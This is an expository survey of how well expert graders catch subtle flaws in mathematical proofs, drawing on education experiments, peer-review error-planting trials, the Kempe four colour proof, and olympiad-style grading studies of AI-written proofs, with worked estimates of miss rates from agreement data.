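# Can expert graders catch subtle flaws in proofs written by AI models?

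## What it means to catch a flaw, and how misses are measured

A mathematical proof is an argument that a claim must be true, and the usual test of a proof is that another mathematician reads it and finds nothing wrong. AI models now write many proofs, answering olympiad problems and research questions in ordinary mathematical prose. Former contestants check the olympiad solutions, and specialists check the research proofs. Their verdicts affect which models look capable and which theorems other people build on, and some researchers train models on them. The number of proofs to check is growing fast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in a single release in October 2026.

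The measured rate at which experts pass incorrect proofs depends on what counts as a flaw and on how researchers find the flaws that graders missed.

### Proofs written for readers

*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two definitions of proof. In theory, a proof is a chain of deductions from axioms that follows formal rules. In practice, it is "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, meets the theoretical definition, and a program checks every step. A natural-language proof aims only to meet the practical definition, so a reader has to judge it.

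*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Each step has exactly one meaning, and the proof divides into self-contained units, with stated premises and conclusions, that a checker can take one at a time. A proof written in prose guarantees neither, so its reader has to hold a long argument in mind and remember which assumptions apply at each point.

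Proofs written in prose also leave out details. Bayer and colleagues note that mathematicians usually defend this by saying that the author could expand any step on request, down to the axioms if necessary. In practice, readers have to do this themselves. In the same article, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives an example from a calculus textbook known for its rigour. A proof in it starts by choosing two points a < b in an interval, although the interval might consist of a single point. The proof is still correct, but readers have to work out what it really means.

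A practised reader fills in missing arguments almost without noticing, and the habit lets bad steps through. The reader may supply an argument that the author never had, or simply assume that one exists. That assumption is often fair with a human author, since people tend to skip what they find routine, but it is less safe with a model. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, helps run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. He describes in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* how hard it was to check the first round of answers, which contained mistakes that nobody who understood the words would make.

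### Errors, gaps and citation faults

An error is a step that is false or does not follow from what came before. A gap is a needed step that the author asserts without proving. A gap is repairable if a competent reader could write the missing lines without changing the rest of the proof. It is fatal if the missing step is false, or if proving it would take an idea that the proof does not contain.

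A slip in a constant may affect nothing later in a proof, while a false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. In 1970 the mathematician Noel Baker published a theorem about the behaviour of certain functions on the complex plane. As Bayer and colleagues recount, one key step concerned two non-overlapping regions without holes. Baker assumed that, for at least one of these regions, the set of points that the function sends into it must consist of separate pieces. The function e^z + z is a counterexample to this assumption. The proof cannot be repaired along Baker's original lines, and in 2022 Bayer and colleagues listed the theorem as an open question again.

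Most cases are less clear, and graders need a rule for them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the report on the project's second round, gives a practical one. An error or gap counted as minor if the referee did not need to see the correction to be confident that a specialist could make it. Because the rule depends on confidence in a repair that nobody has yet written, two referees can find the same gap and classify it differently. The seriousness of a flaw also depends on how the work will be used. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts every alleged error into unreal, minor or substantial, and notes that a slip that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in a production system.

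Citation faults need separate treatment, because some of them leave the mathematics intact. In First Proof's second round, several AI solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, in places line by line, from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Those solutions failed to give credit, but their arguments may still be sound. Other solutions cited papers for results that the papers do not contain, which leaves a gap in the proof wherever a step relies on such a citation. Correctness and citation quality can differ widely. In its third round, First Proof (2026) judged seven of ten solutions by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra correct, but only four of the ten adequately cited.

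### The scales that graders use

Competition graders score each solution from 0 to 7. They usually work from a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step, and often from a reference solution, a proof known to be correct. The scores have no single agreed meaning. The table compares the general rubric for the US and international olympiads, as the olympiad coach Evan Chen summarises it, with the wording that *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) gave to an AI grader, a model that scores proofs.

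| Score | Chen | Mahdavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Problem solved | Perfect |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could repair | Negligible issues |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake, not central | One small flaw |
| 4 | (not listed) | Substantial progress |
| 3 | (not listed) | Partial progress |
| 2 | Lots of genuine progress | Minor progress |
| 1 | Significant non-trivial progress | Trace of understanding |
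| 0 | Busy work, special cases | No progress |

The olympiad rubric is designed to produce few middling scores. Chen explains that graders first decide whether a solution has all the main ideas. If it does, they deduct from 7; if it lacks at least one, they build up from 0. Under older schemes, a contestant who solved only one half of a two-part problem might get 2 points, while one who solved both got 7. Recent international olympiads have moved towards simply adding up points for the parts, so a middling score is now a less reliable sign of whether the proof works. Mahdavi and colleagues marked their own set of proofs on four levels instead, partly because they expected human graders to be less consistent on the full 7-point scale.

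A yes-or-no verdict requires a cutoff score. The judges in Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), *The Open Proof Corpus*, set it at 5, so a proof they marked "correct" may contain a small gap.

Research proofs get verdicts modelled on those of journals. First Proof's second round used four. "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining disagreement was about style. "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that an author could easily correct, and "major revisions" meant a flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to fix. "Reject" meant that the strategy itself was not clearly salvageable. The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes. They told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. "Minor revisions" could therefore mean a small mathematical error or a poor bibliography, as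 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences notes beside a chart of the results. The third round used correctness scores from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a correct solution, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A grader who passes a flawed proof commits a false acceptance, or miss. The miss rate is the share of flawed proofs that graders pass. A grader who fails a correct proof commits a false rejection, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that graders fail. The two rates cover different sets of proofs, so one can be low while the other is high. For example, a grader who rejects every proof has a miss rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 100%.

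The plain names avoid confusion, because papers use "false negative" in opposite ways. Nie and colleagues treat a valid proof as the "positive" case, so their false negative is a correct proof that the checker rejected. Barkallah and colleagues treat a proof that contains an error as the positive case, so their false negative is a missed flaw.

A grader can miss a flaw by not noticing the bad step, or by noticing it and wrongly judging it a repairable gap. More careful reading helps with the first problem, while avoiding the second takes knowledge of the field. A grader can also reject a flawed proof because of a mistaken objection, in which case the verdict counts as correct even though the grader missed the actual flaw. Some studies therefore measure whether a checker found the faulty step, and their results are not comparable with results on verdicts alone.

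### How a miss comes to light

When a grader wrongly rejects a proof, the author has good reason to object and can often settle the matter by writing out the disputed step. Nobody has the same reason to challenge a flawed proof that was accepted, and the grader's records don't distinguish it from the correct ones. Measuring the miss rate therefore requires another source of information, and four are in use.

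Experimenters can count misses directly if they plant the errors themselves, because they then know what there is to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted flaws that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. This method only tests for flaws that someone thought to insert, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to see. Graders who suspect a test may also read more warily than usual.

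A second grader can read the same proof to check for missed flaws. This works on natural mistakes and needs no preparation. If the graders disagree, at least one verdict is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal flaws that both graders overlook.

Sometimes the flaw is found later. Baker's proof stood for about half a century, during which other mathematicians published results that depended on it and adapted its faulty method. Barkallah and colleagues used such discoveries to build a test set of 100 papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. These errors come from real research, but the set includes only those that someone found and disclosed. An error in a paper with few readers can go unnoticed indefinitely. Lamport cites evidence that about a third of published mathematics papers contain significant errors, and no list of corrections could refute that estimate, because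 such lists omit the errors nobody has found.

Finally, someone can translate the proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. The program gives a definite yes or no, but only about the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues wrote that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A successful check also doesn't show that the written proof was sound, because whoever translated it may have fixed a gap while doing so.

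### From agreement to a miss rate

Second graders supply much of the available evidence, usually as an agreement rate: the share of proofs on which two graders give the same verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of them. To get from there to an error rate, suppose that each judge errs on a share e of proofs, independently of the other. The two disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Then

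1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.904,

and e is about 5%, the figure that Dekoninck and colleagues themselves derive.

The 5% error rate e combines misses with false rejections, so it is not the miss rate. If half the proofs are flawed and judges err only by missing flaws, all the disagreement falls on the flawed half. The miss rate b then satisfies 0.5 × 2b(1 − b) = 0.096, which gives about 11%. The assumption about how judges err is plausible, since Dekoninck and colleagues traced most inconsistencies between judges to overlooked errors.

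The miss rate could be even higher than 11%, because both calculations assume that the judges err independently, and two experts with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 100 proofs are flawed, and that 10 of the flawed ones contain a mistake neither judge can see. The judges agree on those 10, but wrongly. If each judge independently misses about 14% of the other 40 flawed proofs, overall agreement is again 90.4%, yet each has passed about 31% of the flawed proofs. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the judges miss far fewer flaws.

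Agreement can also be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass half of all proofs, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and an observed agreement of 90.4% gives a kappa of 0.81. If each passes only one proof in ten, the agreement expected by chance is 82%, and the same 90.4% gives a kappa of 0.47. Mahdavi and colleagues warn of this effect in sets of proofs where most solutions get the same grade.

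Researchers often measure agreement on the 0 to 7 scale with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 7 counts 49 times as much as a 6 against a 7. Two experts graded the 48 doctored solutions of Ospanov and colleagues. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Where the pass mark is 5, a one-point difference can still decide whether a proof passes. Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance, so it still rises when both graders miss the same flaw.

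### How much an acceptance is worth

Someone who relies on an accepted proof wants to know how likely it is to be correct, and the miss rate does not answer that by itself. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, a the false rejection rate and b the miss rate. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b).

Suppose graders reject 5% of correct proofs (a = 5%) and accept 10% of flawed ones (b = 10%). If half the submissions are correct, about 90% of the accepted proofs are correct. With the same graders, that figure drops to 51% if one submission in ten is correct, and to about 9% if one in a hundred is. Expert approval is therefore weakest as evidence when models try many hard problems and seldom succeed. Overall accuracy hides this problem because, as Nie and colleagues observe, a checker can score well by rejecting everything when valid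 solutions are rare.

They measure workload with the reciprocal of the same formula, which gives the number of proofs that pass an automated filter for each valid proof that passes. If one submission in ten is correct and the rates above hold, that number is nearly two.

When correct proofs are rare, reducing misses helps far more than reducing false rejections. With p = 0.1, halving the false rejection rate raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 51% to only 52%, while halving the miss rate raises it to 68%. One way to reduce misses is to require two graders to pass every proof. If they err independently, the miss rate falls from 10% to 1% and about 91% of accepted proofs are correct, though false rejections nearly double. But if half of each grader's misses come from flaws that no grader would see, the miss rate stays above 5% and only about 66% of accepted proofs are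 correct.

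## Experiments on mathematicians and referees reading flawed human work

Researchers in mathematics education were testing how well people check proofs long before AI models wrote any. Their experiments give a baseline for how well experts do this, but it is narrow because most of the arguments were short and supported results the participants already believed.

### Clear flaws in short proofs

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed eight undergraduates four attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The Seldens considered one attempt valid and the other three seriously flawed. The students' initial judgments were at chance level, but improved once the interviewer's questions made them reconsider.

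Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same four arguments to eight research-active mathematicians, none of them a number theorist, and asked them to think aloud. He added four harder arguments of the kind a mathematician might send to an expository journal. One was an invalid proof, which he wrote himself, that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. It relies on the false claim that every number of the form 4k + 1 has a prime factor of the same form. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3.

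*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reused five of these arguments and added one from calculus. The participants were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. The table shows how many readers accepted each argument.

| Argument | Main defect | Weber's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's students |
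|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 divides n, by odd and even cases | Bad algebra, assumes the conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 3 divides n, directly | Assumes the conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | False claim about factors | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| 3 divides n, by contradiction | Awkward wording | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 3 divides n, in five lines | Key step has no stated reason | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
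| Integral of 1/x | Unstated assumptions | not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The mathematicians never missed the flaw in 60 verdicts on three clearly flawed arguments, while the students accepted the same arguments in 28 of 54 verdicts. Because the 60 verdicts cover only three flaws, two of which appear by the second line of the proof, they don't show that the experts' miss rate is below about 5%, as 60 independent tests on a wide range of flaws would.

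The experts had more trouble with longer arguments, even correct ones. All eight of Weber's mathematicians read a valid 20-line proof about odd perfect numbers. Four accepted it, three could not decide, and one called it "probably valid" but wanted more time. Nobody in the study spent more than twenty minutes on a single proof, whereas a referee may take weeks.

### How experts check a step

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that could reasonably be judged. Readers accepted the claim at once, without comment, 122 times and after some thought 77 times. They rejected it 20 times and could not decide six times.

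The reader worked out something close to a proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases. The reader relied on an informal reason in 33 cases and on examples in 19. One mathematician read the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even, worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but a false claim that holds for a = 2 would have passed the same check. Weber suggests that readers who took such shortcuts may have seen how to turn their examples into a general argument, or may have wanted only a high degree of confidence before reading on.

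Experts do not always describe their own reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said that they first look over a proof for its structure and then go through it line by line. When Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements, they found no such first pass. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. They moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than students did, and spent 45% of their time on formulas, compared with 55% for students. Both habits are consistent with working out why each line follows from the one before. Inglis and Alcock also found no skimming when experts read whole research papers (*Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, 2018).

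Telling people to look for errors may not change much about how they read a proof. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded readers' eye movements under instructions either to check a proof or to understand it, and found negligible differences. However, someone can look at the same line with more or less suspicion, and eye movements may not show the difference.

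The supposed author affects how suspicious readers are. Four of Weber's mathematicians said they would more readily assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to justify it if a colleague had. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) tested this by showing nine mathematicians slightly abridged proofs, first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. Most accepted the colleague's text and became more critical when told that a student had written it. This was partly because of what teachers want students to spell out, but one participant admitted to assuming that the colleague's version was correct while reading it. A model's fluent prose can lead readers to give it the same benefit of the doubt, whether or not the argument works.

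### Disagreement about gaps

The five-line argument in the table goes straight from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". The step is true because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed the gap and knew the step was true, but they disagreed about whether a student in an introductory course could use this fact without stating it. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned.

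The calculus argument divided readers for less obvious reasons. It starts from the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ, which fails at k = −1, and chooses the constant of integration so that the integral becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). This expression approaches ln x as k approaches −1, and ln x is therefore taken to be the integral of 1/x. One of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians objected that the definitions of e and the logarithm were not given, so the argument might be circular. Another thought it was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". The last step also swaps a limit and an integral, which is valid here but needs justification.

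In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an elementary argument was valid. Hanna and Larvor report in *As Thurston Says?* that 29 judged it valid and 80 invalid, so two participants picked at random would agree only about 61% of the time. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident. When the researchers showed the accepters an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most of them kept their verdict.

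Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The mathematicians who accepted the argument refused to change their minds, which supports this conclusion, since someone who had merely overlooked an error would probably concede once they saw it. Hanna and Larvor think the conclusion is premature. They point out that nobody knows how carefully the participants read, and that people tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. Some who accepted the argument may also have meant that it was a good enough recipe for a valid proof. This caution seems right. The gaps in the calculus argument are repairable, so the 27% who accepted it did not necessarily miss a fatal flaw. The figure measures how often experts accept a gap that most of their colleagues would reject.

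A later experiment found more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The participants disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the ordinary proofs were valid. This is good evidence that experts seldom reject an ordinary, correct proof, but it doesn't show how often they miss flaws, because the ordinary proofs had none. It also doesn't explain the split over the calculus argument, which used neither pictures nor computers.

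Inglis and Alcock had suggested that conversation could show whether two readers disagreed because one had missed a problem or because their standards differed. If one had simply missed a problem, they should quickly come to agree. In research mathematics, such conversations sometimes fail to produce agreement. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) describes the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's 500-page proof of the abc conjecture, a major claim about sums of whole numbers. Several mathematicians independently reported a gap at one corollary in the third of the proof's four papers. Two of these critics, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto in March 2018 and discussed it with Mochizuki for most of a week, but neither side persuaded the other. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021 with the proof of that corollary broadly unchanged.

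### Errors planted in medical papers

Referees check whole manuscripts, which takes far longer than checking a few lines of algebra. Medical journals have tested their reviewers on whole manuscripts by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers reported.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, the 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Overall, reviewers found a little over three of the ten major errors, and about two-thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

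Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) found much the same in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They took a paper already accepted by a general medical journal, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group did not know it was part of an experiment, and its results did not differ notably from the others.

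Training had only small effects on reviewers' ability to detect errors in one experiment. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. They sent each reviewer three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the later two.

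These percentages do not apply directly to proofs. A medical reviewer may notice a weakness and decide it is not worth mentioning, but the trials count it as missed. Many of the planted errors concern how a study was designed or reported, where reviewers can reasonably differ about what matters, whereas a counterexample can often show that a step in a proof is false. Weber's fake proof about primes was also planted, and every mathematician who read it rejected it.

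Reviewers can reject a bad paper while missing most of its errors, as most of Baxt and colleagues' reviewers did. In Schroter and colleagues' first paper, reviewers found an average of 29% of the nine major errors. If each error independently had that chance of being found, a reviewer would find at least one about 95% of the time. If the paper contained only one major error, the reviewer would miss it 71% of the time. A referee who misses the one fatal step in an otherwise sound proof has no other errors to find.

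### Graders of student proofs

Teaching assistants check many proofs, with a marking scheme and usually a model answer. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, took 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course on economics and computing. A graduate assistant and an undergraduate assistant graded each answer independently. They gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time. Agreement was nearly perfect on the first two parts but fell to 73% and 70% on the next two.

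When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. If they erred independently and equally often, an agreement rate of 87% means that each gave the wrong grade at most about 7% of the time, and a rate of 70% means at most about 18%. The figures for single parts are rough because there were only 30 answers. When the AI grader in the same study disagreed with the assistants, it had often found the same mistakes but penalized them more heavily.

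Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2024), in *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*, compared graders against a firmer standard. They used nearly 3,600 student proofs by induction, a method that proves a statement for a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Several researchers independently graded each proof on seven points, such as stating the inductive hypothesis, and then met to discuss their disagreements. Zhao and colleagues treated the resulting grades as correct. They then recruited human graders to mark the same proofs, and their best AI grader matched the researchers' grades more often than most of the recruited graders did.

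A grader can disagree with the labels without having missed a flaw. The research team had originally allowed partial credit, but Zhao and colleagues counted every partly correct step as incorrect. A grader who noticed a small omission and let it pass would therefore count as wrong, just like one who never noticed it. Still, even on standard exercises with detailed grading instructions, the human graders disagreed with the agreed answers often enough that a simple program did better.

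### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border differ. William Story, an editor of the journal, read it closely enough to add a note correcting minor oversights, but the fatal flaw went unnoticed for eleven years.

Kempe began with the correct fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the region can take the fourth.

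The proof correctly handles the case where the region instead has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour and every region that can be reached from it through only red and blue regions form what is now called a Kempe chain. If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue and makes red free. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A green and yellow chain starting from the green neighbour then cannot reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping its colours makes green free.

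With five neighbours, one colour may appear twice. Let the order be red, blue, red, yellow, green. If the blue neighbour has no blue and yellow chain to the yellow neighbour, or no blue and green chain to the green one, a single swap makes blue free. Otherwise both chains exist, and Kempe used them as two fences:

1. The blue and yellow fence cuts off the red neighbour between blue and yellow from the green neighbour. Swapping red and green in the chain that starts there turns this red neighbour green.
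2. The blue and green fence cuts off the red neighbour between green and blue from the yellow neighbour. Swapping red and yellow in the chain that starts there turns this red neighbour yellow.

Both red neighbours have now changed colour, so red seems free. Each swap is valid by itself, but the two fences can cross at a blue region, and then swapping red and green can turn part of the blue and green fence red. With that fence broken, the red and yellow chain may reach the yellow neighbour. Swapping red and yellow then turns that neighbour red, and no colour is free.

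In *Map-Colour Theorem* (1890), Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which this happens. The map can be coloured with four colours, so Heawood had refuted the proof and left the theorem open. He also showed that Kempe's method proves that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using Kempe chains and a computer check of a very large number of cases.

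Few people may check a proof again after it is published. Greiffenhagen, in *Social Studies of Science*, contrasts a referee's reading with that of researchers, who look through a paper for passages that might help their own work. One of Weber's mathematicians admitted to skipping the proofs in papers when already convinced that the result was true. Kempe's theorem was true, so relying on it would never have led anyone to a contradiction that exposed the mistake in his proof.

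## Competition-style grading of model proofs

In early 2025, AI models could rarely write a correct olympiad proof. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert graders mark several models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. By July, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The strongest models now work well beyond olympiad level, as GPT-6 Astra's results on First Proof's research problems showed.

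Large collections of expert verdicts on model proofs still come mostly from competition-style grading, and most of those proofs date from 2025. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer naive errors, such as proving a general claim from a few examples, than earlier models. If that trend has continued, graders now see fewer obvious flaws, and may miss flaws in newer proofs at a higher rate than they did in 2025 proofs.

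### How a grading study runs

Researchers choose a set of problems, have models write full proofs, and remove the models' names. A grader reads each proof alongside the problem, usually with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and gives a verdict or score with a short written reason. A second grader reads some or all of the proofs. If the two disagree, they discuss the proof or pass it to a third person. Hiding the names keeps graders from favouring a particular system, but they still know that a model wrote the proof.

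Five studies broadly follow this pattern. Dekoninck and colleagues built the largest collection, the Open Proof Corpus. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) grades olympiad proofs on a problem set called IMO-ProofBench, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar set, ProofBench. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university courses, and *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) includes graduate-level proofs about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links.

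| Study | Proofs | Human graders | Scale | Human verdicts compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062 | 13 former IMO contestants or national finalists | Correct or incorrect | A second judge, on about 10% |
| Luong and colleagues | 840, from 14 public models | Olympiad experts | 0 to 7 | An AI grader |
| Ma and colleagues | 435 | Experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience | 0 to 7 | A second expert, on 41% |
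| Gonzalez and colleagues | Over 1,300 | 48 people with PhD-level training | Six levels from 0 to 1 | A second expert where possible |
| Nader and colleagues | 110 | 3 university teachers | 0, 0.5 or 1, then correct or incorrect | Two other experts, on all |

Graders in these studies work faster than journal referees. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus finished in four weeks, averaging about 15 proofs each per day. Gonzalez and colleagues' evaluators spent over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. If two experts read each proof, each reading took about half that time.

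A marking scheme can hide a serious flaw by converting it into lost points. Ma and colleagues print the scheme for a 2025 olympiad problem on proving that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for a lemma that finishes the proof. A flawed lemma limits the score to 5, so a study that counted every score of 5 or more as correct could pass a proof whose final lemma fails.

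Dekoninck and colleagues used a cutoff of 5 and gave their judges specific rules about gaps. Judges had to mark a proof incorrect if it called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, left out a long calculation, or used a theorem that they could not quickly find online. In each case, they had to assume that the model did not know how to prove the missing part. These rules counter judges' habit of filling in an author's missing arguments. As a result, some proofs marked incorrect in the corpus have a gap that a competent reader could repair.

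### What the 90.4% figure measures

In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges read each of about 500 proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. This rate doesn't measure how often the judges were right, because nobody had an independent way to tell which proofs were correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues nevertheless use 90.4% as the human baseline in a table of judging accuracy, where GPT-5 scores 89.3% with one reading and 90.8% with a majority vote over five. The scores for AI judges measure agreement with human verdicts on a separate test set of 292 proofs. If those verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 95% of the time, and GPT-5's 90.8% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 5%. By this measure GPT-5 is about as good as one human judge, provided its errors are independent of theirs. If GPT-5 and the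 human judges tend to miss the same flaws, the figures overstate the accuracy of both.

In a pilot phase, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, roughly 35% of them twice. If the total number of doubly graded proofs includes these, they make up about a fifth of it. The organisers' close supervision probably raised agreement among the pilot judges, but the unfinished instructions probably lowered it.

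The judges could decline to grade a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. The agreement rate therefore covers only proofs they felt able to assess, and may exclude many of the long, convoluted ones in which flaws are hardest to find.

Judges could also mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of proofs, or at most about 150. An error rate of 5% implies about 250 wrong verdicts across the corpus. Even if every uncertain verdict was wrong, at least about 100 wrong verdicts came from judges who reported no doubt. Judges also got little warning from the proofs. The prompt included an instruction for models to say when they were unsure of a step, but only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained an admission that the model could not solve the problem.

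Most disagreements in the corpus concerned whether a flaw existed. The miss rate would be about 11% if half the proofs were flawed, but the corpus's own rejection rate can replace that guess. Let f be the true share of flawed proofs and b the miss rate. If judges err independently and only by missing flaws, one judge rejects a share f(1 − b) of the proofs, which was 57%, and two judges disagree on a share 2fb(1 − b), which was 9.6%. Dividing the second share by twice the first gives

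b = 0.096 / (2 × 0.57) ≈ 8%.

On these assumptions about 62% of the proofs are flawed, and about 12% of the accepted ones are.

The same miss rate leaves a much larger share of flawed proofs among those accepted when the problems are hard. Judges accepted 18% of the best model's proofs on problems from the IMO shortlist, from which the organisers pick the six olympiad problems, and 92% on Irish olympiad problems. If judges miss 8% of flawed proofs in both cases, about 40% of the accepted shortlist proofs are flawed, compared with less than 1% of the accepted Irish ones. The shortlist estimate could be too high, because mistakes in failed attempts at very hard problems may be easier to spot.

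### Disagreements about points

Two graders can see the same flaw and deduct different numbers of points for it. In Ma and colleagues' study, two experts' scores were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the doubly graded proofs. This figure is not comparable with 90.4%, because it counts scores of 4 and 5 as agreement and scores of 1 and 3 as disagreement, regardless of whether the two graders would reach the same verdict on the proof.

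The two experts discussed their reasons when their scores differed by more than one point, as they did on about 22 proofs. They had to agree on one of four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). Disputes over whether a proof deserves a 6 or a 7 are often about whether a flaw exists at all, while disputes within the middle bands are mostly about how many points to deduct for it. The 87.5% figure doesn't separate these two kinds of dispute. It is also weak evidence about undergraduate mathematics, because the double grading covered all the 2025 problems and two high-school competitions but none of the problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students.

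Ma and colleagues also tested how much a reference solution helps, but with AI graders, not people. The table shows how close OpenAI's o3 came to the experts' final scores when given different materials.

| Material given to o3 | Average error in points | Average over-scoring in points | Within one point of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 | 65.3% |
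| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
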